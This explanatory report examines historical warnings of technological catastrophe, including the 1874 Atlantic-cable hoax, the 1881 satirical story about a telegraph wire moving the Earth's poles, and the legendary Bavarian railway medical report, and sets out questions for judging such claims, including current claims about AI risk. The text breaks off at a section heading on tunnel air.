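# Past Warnings of Technological Catastrophe and What They Teach About Judging New Ones

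## Why old warnings are collected and how to read one

A warning of technological catastrophe is a claim that a technology will cause harm on the scale of a society, a species or the planet. The seven cases below concern telegraph wires, steam railways, the first atomic bomb, gene splicing between organisms, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, particle colliders, and the two-digit years in old computer programs.

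People tend to bring up old warnings about technology when a new one is in the news, usually to argue that because the earlier warnings were wrong, the new one probably is too. This argument from past false alarms is now usually aimed at artificial intelligence, but it is older than the current worry about AI. Jason Feifer, the editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, stated it plainly in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (2018), when the worry was smartphones and social media: "The track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong." He and a collaborator, Louis Anslow, had spent years reading old alarms about dozens of inventions. They concluded that people have little idea how an innovation will affect the world in the long term, and that its impact is "almost never as bad as predicted." Only the second claim supports the argument, since people who can't foresee long-term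 effects can be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic. Feifer did allow that the fears of 2018 might turn out to be justified.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the argument to AI in his June 2023 manifesto *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has sparked a moral panic, which he defined as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, or society, or both. He acknowledged that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about." He objected that panic inflates a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. He used this history to explain why people are frightened, but based his claim that AI will not kill everyone on a separate argument, that software is not alive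 and has no goals.

In the autumn of 2026, columnists were still using old warnings to argue against alarm about AI. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) called the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings." A day later, Marie Boran's column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, listed scares over grey goo, "Frankenfoods" and the first electronic computers, which newspapers in the 1940s described as a monster that might soon be in control. On the same day, the political scientist John Mueller published *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which compares warnings about AI with failed forecasts of war. In one of these, the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving toward a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. In November, in *Artificial Intelligence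 Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) recommended history as "a helpful guide" for times that feel unprecedented.

### The Pessimists Archive

Much of the evidence comes from Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter that republishes old newspaper clippings about the dangers of things now taken for granted. Andreessen cited it and wrote that its history "makes the pattern vividly clear." Its stated purpose is to cure people of fearing new things by showing them what earlier generations feared. Anslow, a writer and technologist, created it. He told the entertainment site Bored Panda that he was frustrated with cynicism about new technologies and with how little credit people give science for making life better. He said he could do it alone because searchable newspaper scans let him do work that used to take a team of archival researchers a long time.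 Feifer told Boulder Weekly in *‘Build For Tomorrow’* that his podcast had the same name for some years before he rebranded it.

In May 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker called the Pessimists Archive "invaluable" for putting modern panics in perspective, and the archive's newsletter displays the remark among its endorsements. The computer scientist Andrew Ng also praised the site in November 2023, and wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would one day appear on it, once the alarm had died down. A guest essayist in the South African Daily Maverick, who had learnt of the archive from Andreessen, described slightly faded articles with "the breathless alarmism highlighted in yellow," all of them amusing in hindsight.

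Anslow reproduces the clippings, so readers can see the original words and go back to the newspaper, which most retellings of old panics don't let them do. But he set out to collect fears that look foolish now, and he did so to make a case. The site credits its supporters with "encouraging and defending technological progress." Searching old newspapers for alarm will turn up plenty, but it won't show what share of all warnings came true. Alan Jacobs, an essayist who annotated Andreessen's manifesto line by line, asked in the margin where the archive included people who had correctly predicted bad outcomes.

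### Catastrophes and complaints

The archive is also limited as evidence about catastrophe because most of it concerns other things. Of the twelve posts at the top of the newsletter's popularity list, only one comes near the subject, a piece on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Anslow calls "the original AI doomer". The others cover topics such as parents and schools opposing beepers, the fuss over the Walkman, the ice trade's hostility to machine-made ice, and a century of predictions that robots would take all the jobs. A typical newsletter reprints a full page from 1906 on "Typewriter Back and Telephone Ear." Feifer's examples are similar. The composer John Philip Sousa feared that the phonograph would replace mothers' lullabies, a doctor in 1852 reported that novels had driven a patient insane, and a Princeton dean blamed the car for letting young people go somewhere other than church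 on Sundays.

These are complaints that a technology harms manners, morals, health or jobs. Some had substance, and losing a trade to a machine is serious for the person it happens to, but none of them predicts the end of a society. A 1906 cartoon from *Punch*, reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *Fears about technology are nothing new*, shows a couple sitting together, each absorbed in a private wireless telegraph. People can still argue about whether the cartoonist was right, partly because the answer depends on taste. Taste matters much less in judging a claim that a machine will destroy the planet, which is either true or false.

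The two kinds also need different explanations. Feifer gives three reasons for technophobia: people expect an invention to replace whatever it affects, they mistake a new form of an old habit for the loss of that habit, and threatened trades protect themselves, as the American dairy industry did when margarine arrived in the 1870s. These reasons explain a quarrel over telephones at the dinner table fairly well, but they don't help us decide whether a particular physical reaction, once started, would stop.

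Writers who make the argument often mix warnings of catastrophe with smaller worries. Boran lists Victorian "bicycle face," a condition cycling supposedly gave women, beside grey goo, the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 thought experiment in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. Of the two, only grey goo would be a catastrophe. Andreessen defines panic as fear for the world or society, but the archive he offers as proof consists mostly of smaller worries. The seven cases below are all warnings of harm on a scale comparable to grey goo, and this report does not discuss complaints about manners, morals and jobs any further.

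### The terms

A mechanism is the chain of causes by which a technology is supposed to produce a disaster. For example, a candle left burning sets fire to a curtain, and the curtain sets fire to the house. When a warning includes a mechanism, critics can test its links, and if any link fails, the disaster cannot happen in that way.

A false alarm is a sincere warning of a disaster that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning. A neighbour who calls the fire brigade over burnt toast has raised one. A prevented disaster is one that did not happen because people acted on a warning, as when a driver replaces worn brakes on a mechanic's advice and so avoids a crash. The two are easy to confuse afterwards because in both cases no disaster happens, as Mueller's essay shows. He counts Morgenthau's prediction of nuclear war among the failed prophecies, yet in the same passage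 he quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented that war, Morgenthau was wrong to say that nothing could be done, but his warning of the danger was not a false alarm.

Scholars of regulation use two related terms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, uses "false negative" for cases where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action, and "regulatory false positive" for cases where governments over-regulated a minor risk or regulated one that did not exist. Not every false alarm is a regulatory false positive, since governments may all have ignored the mistaken warning. The number of false positives also depends heavily on the criteria used. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation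 of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that other people had called false positives and accepted only four. Critics objected that its criteria classed risks as real even where nobody had demonstrated any harm. Each entry in a list of past false alarms is therefore a judgment that has to be defended.

A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, or how often events of a given kind have happened. If the alarm in a block of flats has rung forty times and there was a fire twice, the base rate of fire is one in twenty. The argument from past false alarms relies on a base rate, though people who make it seldom give a number.

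Estimating a probability from past cases requires choosing a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to supply the rate. A thirty-year-old man who smokes has a lower life expectancy in the table for smokers than in the table for all men. Feifer uses the widest class, all of modern human history. He told Boulder Weekly that modern human behaviour began 50,000 years ago, which makes it "statistically unlikely" that everything changes in the small fragment of time in which we live. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) compares only people who have made forecasts about AI and concludes that the alarmed ones have the better record. Neither man disputes the facts about the other's class.

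An upper bound is a figure that someone argues a probability does not exceed. A host who promises no more than fifty guests may expect only thirty. People who repeat an upper bound can easily mistake it for an estimate. A scientist who shows that the chance of an accident is below one in a million may think the true chance is zero, but a newspaper may still report the odds as a million to one.

### Five questions for every case

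The following questions apply to each of the seven cases. They leave out whether the warning sounds absurd today, because that mostly reflects how much people have learnt since.

1. **Did anyone sincerely hold the fear?** Newspapers have always printed jokes and filler, and later writers repeat them with a straight face. Even with a recent scare the trail can mislead. Boran notes that the press tied "grey goo" to the future King Charles, who never used the phrase, and that by 2004 Drexler, who did coin it, wished he hadn't. For an item such as the 1881 story about telegraph wires and the Earth's poles, one has to look for a named person who believed it, preferably in that person's own words.

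2. **Did the person warning know the technology?** Sousa knew music and had no special knowledge of infants. Boran grants that the loudest alarms about AI come from the people building it, and calls this "a genuinely new development." Knowledge does not settle the matter, because insiders have interests too. Andreessen suspects some AI executives of wanting rules that would shut out competitors, and Pitcher thinks that scare stories help the industry to attract investment. A suspect motive is a reason to check a warning more carefully. It cannot show that the mechanism fails.

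3. **Could anyone check the mechanism with the knowledge of the day?** Andreessen asks of AI warnings what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. Those are fair things to ask of any warning, provided one asks them as of its own date. A fear that a student could dismiss now may have been beyond the best scientists when someone first raised it. The opposite happens as well: the means of checking exist and nobody uses them.

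4. **What settled the matter: calculation, experiment, time or precaution?** A calculation or an experiment can settle it before anyone is exposed to the danger. Time is a weaker judge than it looks. It disposes of a flat prediction such as Morgenthau's, that the international system was too unstable to last long, but most warnings worth attention come as probabilities. Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be free, if it does not, to call themselves 90 percent right. He means it as a jibe, and yet the arithmetic is sound. Take someone who starts at even odds between a 10 percent risk and no risk at all. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.9 on one view and 1 on the other, so belief in the risk should fall from 50 percent to 0.45 divided by 0.95, or about 47 percent. Surviving the decade has taught that person almost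 nothing.

5. **What would have happened without the precaution?** This is the question that separates a false alarm from a prevented disaster, and it is the hardest, since nobody can run the years again with the precaution left out. Sometimes there is a substitute. A country or a firm may have skipped the precaution, or scientists may later have measured the thing that people feared and found out how large it was. Failing that, the answer can be no better than the current understanding of the mechanism, and where that is poor the case stays open.

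## Telegraph wires and the Earth's magnetism, 1874 and 1881

By the 1870s the electric telegraph, which sent messages as pulses of current, linked most of the world's large cities. Undersea cables joined Europe to North America, and the Pacific was the last big gap. Two newspaper stories from this period describe the network destroying the planet. In the 1874 story the Atlantic cables are pulling the Earth into the Sun, and in the 1881 story a wire around the globe is about to move the poles. The 1874 story was a hoax. The 1881 story was very probably a joke, though it may have been based on someone's serious theory, and modern writers have retold it as a real fear.

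### The Atlantic cables and the Sun

Early in February 1874, the *Kansas City Times* printed a letter signed J. B. Legendre. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Global Warming Hoax of 1874* gives the full text. Legendre was passing on a story about the late astronomer Giovanni Donati. A friend, an unnamed American scientist, had written to him from Florence with the story after getting it from a member of an Italian scientific society.

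Donati was a real astronomer, a pioneer in the study of starlight who discovered several comets. In the letter, he builds an instrument that shows the Earth's distance from the Sun and reads it daily. On the day the Atlantic cable is laid, the Earth starts to move closer to the Sun. After a French cable follows, the approach speeds up, and Donati comes to think it is growing geometrically. He attributes this to a connection between gravitation and magnetism, though the correspondent suspects that his own informant could hardly follow the reasoning. Donati predicts that Europe will have a tropical climate in twelve years and that the planet will fall into the Sun a few years later. The Italian government is too busy with war to listen. Some wealthy Italians then charter a ship and break the cable, and Donati's instruments show the Earth moving back towards its proper orbit, but the cable is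 soon repaired. Donati dies of age and disappointment, leaving his papers sealed for five years.

The Museum of Hoaxes interprets the idea as being that the cables acted as enormous electromagnets. The letter's only explanation is the phrase about gravitation and magnetism, and because the papers were sealed, nobody could ask to see the measurements until about 1878. An astronomer would have spotted other errors. The letter gives Donati a "green old age", but he died of cholera at forty-six. The Museum dates the start of the drift to 1858, the year of the first Atlantic cable, but that cable failed within weeks, and the letter mentions one laid by the *Great Eastern*, the ship that laid the first lasting Atlantic cable in 1866.

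Anyone could have checked the claim against the length of the year. To make Europe tropical, the Earth would have to be roughly a tenth nearer the Sun. Under Kepler's third law, a smaller orbit means a shorter year, and at that distance the year would be about seven weeks shorter. Even a drift of one part in a thousand would have shortened the year by some thirteen hours, which no observatory could have missed. Astronomers were paying unusual attention to the Sun's distance in 1874 because several governments were preparing expeditions to measure it during the transit of Venus that December.

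Within weeks papers all over the United States had reprinted the letter, under the headline "A Scientific Sensation". h2g2's *A Scientific Sensation* (2017) transcribes it from the front page of the *Wichita City Eagle* of 12 February, where a question mark in brackets follows the words about a geometrical ratio, possibly to show an editor's doubt. The Museum of Hoaxes found no evidence that any paper believed the story. Although the letter predicted that the world had about fifteen years left, editors mostly put it well down the page, between the proceedings of Congress and the price of silver. On 24 February the *New York Daily Tribune* called the idea "absurd" and complained that a new scientific hoax appeared almost every week. In April a few papers were still reporting that Donati had died of the shock, and added that the insurance companies would find this discouraging, but by May the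 story had disappeared.

Newspaper hoaxes of this kind were common. According to the Museum, American writers of the time had few other places to publish what we would now call science fiction, and bored reporters liked to test their readers with stories of man-eating plants and living mastodons. The *Tribune* quoted the naturalist Louis Agassiz, who was angry at the hoaxers but thought that a student of science who fell for a hoax had himself to blame.

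### Jay Gould's wire

In 1881 the railway financier Jay Gould took control of Western Union, which had a near monopoly of the telegraph in the United States. That July the Omaha Daily Bee grudgingly credited him with completing a new ocean cable a year after he began it, and reported that the price of a cable message had dropped from seventy-five cents a word to twenty-five.

The *New York Times*, a vocal opponent of the monopoly, reported a hint from Gould that he would finish "girdling the earth" with a wire by way of Alaska and the Bering Strait, according to Pessimists Archive's *Telegraph Doomers of the 19th Century*. The plan was plausible, since Western Union had begun a line along that route in the 1860s. According to American Heritage's *Almost Russian American Telegraph*, the route covered about a thousand miles from San Francisco to British Columbia, twelve hundred up the Fraser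 River valley, nine hundred through unknown country to the strait, and eighteen hundred more in Siberia. The company gave up the line after the Atlantic cable of 1866 made it unnecessary. In June 1879, *A Pacific Cable* in the Journal of the Telegraph discussed completing the worldwide circuit with a cable from the Pacific coast to Japan and China instead.

The *Times* writer granted that ninety-nine people in a hundred would think Gould's wire a pure benefit, but cited a learned journal to argue that electric currents control the Earth's axis and so determine where the poles are. A continuous wire round the planet would disturb those currents and move the axis. The polar ice would melt and send a flood, polar bears included, over the world, and the solar system's timetable would be upset, making the planets collide. Italy would freeze, and Iceland would have to send there for its ice. Scotland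 would give up oatmeal, and bananas would undermine "the intellect of Edinburgh". African kings would freeze to death at the new North Pole. New Yorkers, living in the tropics, would take to nudity and elephant hunting, and monkeys would replace the squirrels in Central Park. The writer thought that if the public knew all this, it would gladly hang the man who proposed to finish the line, and ended by wondering whether Gould would go on and risk driving people to "lawless violence" in defence of "our beloved and respectable earth".

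The same year the *St James's Gazette* in London ran a shorter and drier version, which the *Bendigo Advertiser* in Australia reprinted as a "Startling Theory". The website Flashbak gives the text in *In 1981 technology stopped the ‘Arctic region becoming equatorial …’*, where the year in the title is a slip for 1881. The *Gazette* credited the idea to "one of the American papers" without naming it. The argument has four steps:

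1. A magnet's polarity depends on an electric current flowing at right angles to the line between its poles.
2. The Earth's polarity depends on electric or heat currents from the Sun, and its polarity probably governs the tilt of its axis.
3. Wires running all the way round the planet, and connected to the ground, would equalise these currents in an instant.
4. The polarity would then change, and the tilt with it, so that the Arctic became equatorial and the tropics polar.

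After that the ice fields would melt, the present human race would drown, and early man would start again on the other side of the world. The globe would also have to change shape, because its polar diameter is twenty-six miles shorter than its equatorial one (the figure is correct), and this would cause tremendous earthquakes. The *Gazette*'s writer concluded that, whether or not the theory was right, something had lately gone wrong with the weather, and perhaps the telegraph wires were "not wholly blameless".

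### Whether anyone was afraid

Pessimists Archive has not found the journal that the *Times* cited, and admits that the story may therefore have been satire. It adds that publishing satire without a label, and letting other papers copy it as far away as Ireland and Australia, would still be "egregious fear mongering". That criticism holds only if readers took the story seriously, and *Times* readers were used to spotting satire.

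On 28 November 1877 The New York Times had published an editorial on Mahlon Loomis, a Washington inventor who said he could telegraph through the air without wires. Like the piece on Gould, it starts with a fairly sober description of the invention and then lists growing dangers. The writer predicts that messages will drop from the sky down every lightning rod. A violent speech may strike a mother in the nursery, and a Congressional joke may strike a clergyman in his pulpit and leave him an idiot for life. German words of six syllables will dent ships' decks. The editorial is plainly a joke, and it ends with the same threat of mob justice as the article about Gould, calling on Loomis to abandon the invention peaceably or have the public treat him as a "reckless, unprincipled, and dangerous inventor". Pessimists Archive also quotes an earlier *Times* remark that Thomas Edison had invented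 too many things and that people were coming to think he should hang, which reads like a similar joke.

William Livingston Alden, the resident humorist of the *Times*, wrote a good deal of this material. His book *Shooting Stars* (1878) collects pieces from what he called the paper's "sixth column". In one of them, "Popular Electricity", he claims that currents in the Earth flow from pole to pole, so a man sleeps well only if his bed is in line with the Earth's axis. He also claims that cats howl at night because the currents tear through them sideways when they sit on fences running east and west, though they feel nothing on fences running north and south. In "Scientific Mendacity" he pretends not to know that a saw-mill "dog" is a clamp for holding logs. He reads a technical description of one as a report on a living animal, gets angrier with every sentence, and concludes that the man who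 wrote it must die. Alden published more than a hundred further columns in *The Comic Liar* (1882).

The 1881 piece includes African kings, mock science about earth currents, and violent threats against scientists. These make Alden a plausible author, but nobody has shown that he wrote it. The paper published its editorials unsigned, and a colleague could easily have copied a style that readers enjoyed.

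The *Gazette*'s version is the best evidence that the theory had a sincere source. Its technical sentences about polarity and the ecliptic read like an attempt to reason, and they differ so much from the *Times* piece that both papers may have drawn on a third text, possibly by a crank who believed the theory. If so, both papers were mocking him. No such author has been identified, and no other physicist, politician or telegraph company seems to have thought the theory worth answering.

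Other fears did circulate in 1881. A rhyme credited to the Tudor prophetess Mother Shipton said the world would end that year, although a Victorian publisher had forged it in 1862. *The End of the World*, an article published on 29 September in a New Zealand newspaper, the Napier *Daily Telegraph*, and now held in the national newspaper archive, Papers Past, surveyed the current fears. It listed two comets, extreme heat, an approaching plague, the murder of princes and the dangers of dynamite, and mentioned a prophetic brochure on sale in the streets of Paris. It said the alarm had "hardly risen to a panic". The list does not include telegraph wires. One paper's list can't prove that nobody worried about them, but one would expect to find the worry there if it had spread.

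Even so, the story is now retold as a real fear. Freethink's *Today, people fear Twitter. In the 1850s, they feared telegrams*, an article first published by Big Think, puts it under the heading "Telegrams will destroy Earth" and gives no hint that it was satire. The article connects the prediction with the arrival of the transatlantic wires, which had been working for fifteen years when Gould's plan came up. It repeats the details about the forest in Central Park, the frozen Africa and the colliding planets but leaves out the oatmeal, the nudity and the hanging, which show readers that the story was a joke. Modern readers also see the clipping without the column about cats that the same subscribers had laughed at.

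Until a sincere believer turns up, neither the 1874 letter nor the 1881 articles belong in a count of past false alarms.

### What a wire round the world would do

The mechanism can still be tested as if it had been a serious proposal. The *Gazette*'s first step was sound, because a loop of wire carrying a current behaves like a magnet at right angles to the loop, as the French physicist André-Marie Ampère showed in the 1820s. Physicists express the strength of such a magnet as its magnetic moment, which for a flat loop is the current multiplied by the area inside it.

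A telegraph line of the period carried something like 0.01 ampere. The largest possible loop on the Earth's surface follows the equator and has a radius of 6.37 million metres, so its area is π × (6.37 × 10⁶)², or about 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The magnetic moment is therefore

0.01 × 1.27 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² ampere square metres.

The Earth's magnetic moment is about 8 × 10²², some sixty billion times the wire's. To match it, the wire would have to carry about 600 million amperes, and it would vaporise long before the current got that high. At roughly twelve ohms a mile, typical of heavy iron telegraph wire, that current would give off several hundred thousand times as much heat as the whole Earth receives from the Sun.

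The figure of 1.3 × 10¹² is also an upper bound. Gould's route ran through Alaska and Siberia, and a loop that far north encloses much less area than the equator does. Engineers also built telegraph lines in sections, each with its own battery and grounded at both ends, so the current went out by the wire and came back through the earth beneath instead of circling the world. The magnetic fields of the two flows nearly cancel at a distance.

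The *Gazette*'s third step, in which the wire short-circuits the planet, also fails because the Southern Ocean already forms a continuous conductor around the Earth. Even at its narrowest point, south of Cape Horn, it is hundreds of miles wide and around two miles deep. Salt water conducts much less well than iron, but the ocean is so large that it carries current tens of millions of times more easily than a telegraph wire of the same length. Adding a wire could not have equalised anything that the sea had not already equalised.

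A reader in 1881 could have known most of this. In 1839 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss published an analysis of magnetic measurements from around the world. A field whose source lies inside the globe varies over the surface in a different pattern from one whose source lies outside, and Gauss found that practically all of the Earth's field came from within. This contradicts the *Gazette*'s second step, that the Earth's polarity comes from the Sun. Gauss also calculated how strong the source must be. Producing the field with one-pound steel bar magnets would take about eight of them in every cubic metre of the planet. Scientists did not learn until the twentieth century that the source is electric currents in the moving liquid iron of the core, but a reader in 1881 didn't need to know this to see that a thin wire on the surface was far too weak to rival it.

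### Why magnetism does not hold the axis

Even if the wire had changed the Earth's magnetism, the axis would have stayed where it was, because a spinning body keeps its axis unless something outside it applies a twisting force. The wire and the core are both parts of the Earth. If the wire pushes on the core, the core pushes back equally hard, and the rotation of the planet as a whole does not change.

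The only outside magnetic field that could twist the Earth is the weak one between the planets, which is about ten thousand times weaker than the field at the Earth's surface. Even if it always twisted the Earth in the same direction, it would take about eight billion years to tilt the axis by one degree, and its direction changes every few days. Gould's wire would have added a twist of about 6,400 newton metres, roughly what two or three heavy lorry engines produce. The pull of the Moon and Sun on the Earth's equatorial bulge twists the planet tens of millions of times harder than the field between the planets does, yet it only swings the axis round a circle once in about 26,000 years.

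Long before 1881, observers had evidence that the Earth's magnetism could shift without moving its axis. The explorer James Clark Ross reached the north magnetic pole in 1831 and found it about twenty degrees of latitude from the geographical one. In London the compass needle pointed some eleven degrees east of true north in 1580 and more than twenty-four degrees west of it by about 1820, a swing of about thirty-five degrees, yet London was no nearer the pole. Geologists have since learnt from old lava flows that the field has reversed hundreds of times without the planet turning over.

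Scientists of the period did discuss whether the poles could move. In 1877 the mathematician George Darwin, a son of Charles, calculated how far they would shift if whole continents rose or sank, and got a few degrees at most. Moving that much rock can shift the poles because it changes how the planet's weight is distributed, which a telegraph wire does not do.

A British cable crossed the Pacific in 1902 and an American one in 1903, closing the last gap in the telegraph lines around the world.

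### Storms in the wires

The Earth's magnetism affects telegraph wires, rather than the reverse, and telegraph engineers had known of the connection since the 1840s. Walker reported in *On Magnetic Storms and Earth-Currents* (1861) that operators had noticed disturbed needles very soon after the first lines opened. He quoted his own diary for 8 May 1847, when the instrument at Tonbridge in Kent stuck at "wait" for four minutes. Barlow described in *On the Spontaneous Electrical Currents Observed in the Wires* (1849) how needles moved by themselves on the Midland Railway's telegraph, which he had built as the company's engineer.

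The cause is a magnetic storm, in which bursts of charged particles from the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field. A changing magnetic field drives a current through any closed circuit in its path, and a telegraph line with both ends in the ground is a closed circuit many miles long.

The largest storm of the telegraph age came in two waves, on 28 August and 2 September 1859, with brilliant auroras. Prescott collected operators' reports of it in *History, Theory and Practice of the Electric Telegraph* (1860). The first wave made lines useless for business across the northern United States and Canada. At Pittsburgh, streams of fire appeared when the operator broke the circuit, and the coils became too hot to touch. When an operator in Washington named Royce grazed a ground wire with his forehead, an old man sitting opposite saw a spark jump from his head. On the morning of the second wave,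 the auroral current was interfering with the batteries, so the Boston operator suggested to his colleague in Portland that they both disconnect them. They then worked the line for more than two hours on the auroral current alone, and the Portland operator said it was steadier than before. Prescott wrote that the waves of current often equalled the output of two hundred Grove cells, a common battery of the time, or nearly 400 volts.

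On 17 November 1882, a year after newspapers reported on Gould's wire, a magnetic storm again disrupted telegraph service. The United States Geological Survey's *The Electric Storm of November 1882* describes buzzing telephone lines, melted telegraph equipment and a Western Union office that caught fire half a dozen times. Some scientists suspected that auroras and magnetic storms were related, but no one knew how.

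These storms changed the Earth's magnetic field, the effect feared in the 1881 theory, on a scale that no telegraph company could approach. The figures below are in nanotesla, or billionths of a tesla, the standard unit of magnetic field.

| Source of magnetic field | Strength in nanotesla |
|---|---|
| Wire round the equator at 0.01 ampere, felt at the Earth's centre | 0.000001 |
| The same wire, felt from one metre away | 2 |
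| Change at Bombay during the storm of September 1859 | about 1,600 |
| The Earth's steady field at the surface | 25,000 to 65,000 |

The 1859 storm changed the field over a billion times more than a wire around the Earth would have, and astronomers saw no movement of the pole. Most telegraph operators over forty in 1881 remembered the storm, and it could have reassured anyone who worried about the wire. Magnetic storms still endanger equipment, and the Geological Survey runs fourteen magnetic observatories because a strong enough storm can black out a power grid.

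### Radio and phone masts

Later communications inventions did sincerely frighten people, though on weaker theories than the *Gazette*'s. In the 1920s some newspaper readers, farmers among them, blamed the new radio stations for wet summers or droughts, and meteorologists had to explain why they were wrong. The transmitters had little power compared with sunshine. The BBC's long-wave transmitter at Daventry, very large when it opened in 1925, put out about 25 kilowatts, which is what strong sunshine delivers to a patch of ground five metres square.

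In the 1874 letter wealthy Italians broke a cable to save the world, and in the spring of 2020 people in Britain really did attack the mobile phone network. A rumour had spread online that 5G, fifth-generation mobile technology, caused COVID-19 or weakened the body's defences against it. In April arsonists began setting fire to phone masts around Birmingham and Liverpool, and within weeks there had been dozens of attacks in Britain and others in the Netherlands and elsewhere. Many of the masts did not carry 5G, and one damaged mast served the emergency hospital in Birmingham. People also threatened and abused telephone engineers in the street.

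The disease is caused by a virus, which radio waves cannot carry, and Iran had one of the worst early outbreaks with almost no 5G. The waves also cannot damage cells the way X-rays do, because a photon at the frequencies Britain was using has about 1/250,000 of the energy needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms. This information was easy to find in April 2020. That June, a court in Liverpool sentenced a man to three years in prison for burning a mast in Kirkby after reading about the theory online.

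## Steam railways, speed and tunnels, 1825 to 1870

The Stockton and Darlington Railway in the north of England began running steam trains in 1825, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first to link two large cities by steam, followed in 1830. By 1870 most of Britain's main lines were open. Writers who collect old fears of technology often draw on this period, but the two railway fears they quote most are no better sourced than the 1881 joke about telegraph wires. Other people published their fears of railways under their own names and gave reasons, and some of them were right.

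Only the first fear below comes close to a warning of catastrophe, because it extended even to people who watched a train go by. The others concerned passengers and railway workers, but they are useful here because engineers, doctors and government inspectors tested them at the time, and the results survive.

### The Bavarian medical report

According to the usual story, Bavaria's highest medical board advised against steam travel in about 1835, shortly before Germany's first steam railway opened between Nuremberg and Fürth. The board warned that rapid motion would give passengers a brain disease called "delirium furiosum", or raving madness. It said that even the sight of a speeding locomotive could bring on the disease, so if people insisted on travelling, the state should protect bystanders with a fence at least six feet high on both sides of the track. Gizmodo has retold this as a real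 study that gave the panic academic backing.

Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, traced the story through the books that repeat it. The first historian to cite the report was Heinrich von Treitschke, a Prussian who used it to ridicule the southern German states as small-minded. Joerges's footnote dates the citation to 1889, but the journal volume it names came out in 1879. The website *When the World Shook* also gives 1879, and credits the German researcher Michael Schmalenstroer with tracing the story to that year and finding that Bavaria had no medical board of that name in 1835. The earliest known mention therefore comes 44 years after the supposed event, from a writer with a reason to make Bavarians look foolish.

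Later historians cited Treitschke or one another, and editors printed the text in collections of historical documents, which made it look authentic. Adolf Hitler retold the story in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts, joking that the wooden fences had gone but they still had boards in front of their heads, a German idiom for being dense.

The historian Franz Feldhaus expressed doubts as early as 1920, and researchers then searched the Bavarian archives several times without finding the report. One of them, C. Nörrenberg, called his 1930 article "The Legend of delirium furiosum: a Legend". In a 1984 book on opposition to technology, Rolf Peter Sieferle wrote that the Nuremberg transport archive had concluded that the report never existed. He also examined evidence that seemed to favour it. The text survives in two slightly different wordings, as if two people had translated a lost Latin original,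 but Bavarian doctors had stopped writing their opinions in Latin by then. A book for the railway's 150th anniversary suggests that the story began with a barber and "second class healer" who went about saying that steam and speed caused illness and that even onlookers could get vertigo. Joerges wrote partly in jest, and at one point argues that the failure to find the report proves that it existed, but his footnotes are a serious guide to the German research.

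Bavarian experts did give opinions on railways, which Deutinger (2012) describes from the archive of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*. In 1815 the mining official Joseph von Baader applied for a patent on a system of iron railways, worked mainly by horses, and three members of the academy examined it. One thought it new and workable but useful only in certain districts. Another wanted the state to keep supporting the idea. The third, Julius Konrad von Yelin, criticised its mechanical flaws and its cost, which he had not been asked to assess. In 1826 Baader demonstrated a 250-metre test track in the park of the Nymphenburg palace. The academy's observers applauded but would not say whether the system would work on a large scale. A panel of government officials decided that railways might pay in special cases but never in general.

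The officials badly misjudged the commercial prospects of railways, but none of the objections Deutinger reports concerns health. When the Nuremberg line opened in December 1835, its trains ran at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour, slower than a galloping horse.

### Lardner and the suffocating passengers

Dionysius Lardner was an Irish science writer and the first professor of natural philosophy and astronomy at what is now University College London. People who collect bad predictions credit him with the remark that high-speed rail travel was impossible because "passengers, unable to breathe, would die of asphyxia." The car blog Hooniverse, which found the quotation in a Californian newspaper column opposing a high-speed line, says there is no record of Lardner holding this view.

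Similar stories are told about travel before the railways. Richard Pike's collection *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes* (1884) includes one about Lord Campbell, a future Lord Chancellor, on his first coach journey from Scotland to London. Someone seriously advised him to rest for a day at York, saying that several passengers who went straight through had died of apoplexy from moving at eight miles an hour. Pike published this long after the journey, so it may be no more reliable than the remark about asphyxia.

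People misquoted Lardner even in his lifetime. In August 1853 Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* corrected an American politician and a Boston farming journal, which had both claimed he proved that no steamship could cross the Atlantic. The magazine replied that he had affirmed "the very contrary", and gave the page numbers. This was a little generous to him, because in the mid-1830s he had argued that the steamers of the day could not carry enough coal to make the direct passage dependable. In 1838 two ships steamed across, arriving within a day of each other.

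The remark about suffocation may have grown out of a real quarrel. Pragnell (2016), in *Early British Railway Tunnels*, notes that Lardner disagreed with Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, about what would happen if a train's brakes failed in the Box Tunnel. The tunnel runs for about 2,940 metres between Bath and Chippenham and slopes down one metre in every hundred. In the usual version of the story, Lardner said the train would come out at 120 miles an hour, and Brunel replied that Lardner had forgotten friction and air resistance.

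The figure is too high even without them. A train going through the tunnel drops about 29 metres. If nothing slowed it, its final speed *v* would depend on its entry speed *u*, the drop *h* and the acceleration of gravity *g*:

v² = u² + 2gh

A train entering at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) would come out at √(180 + 577) = 27.5 metres a second, or about 62 miles an hour. Either Lardner made a serious mistake or the number grew as people retold the story.

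### The air in tunnels

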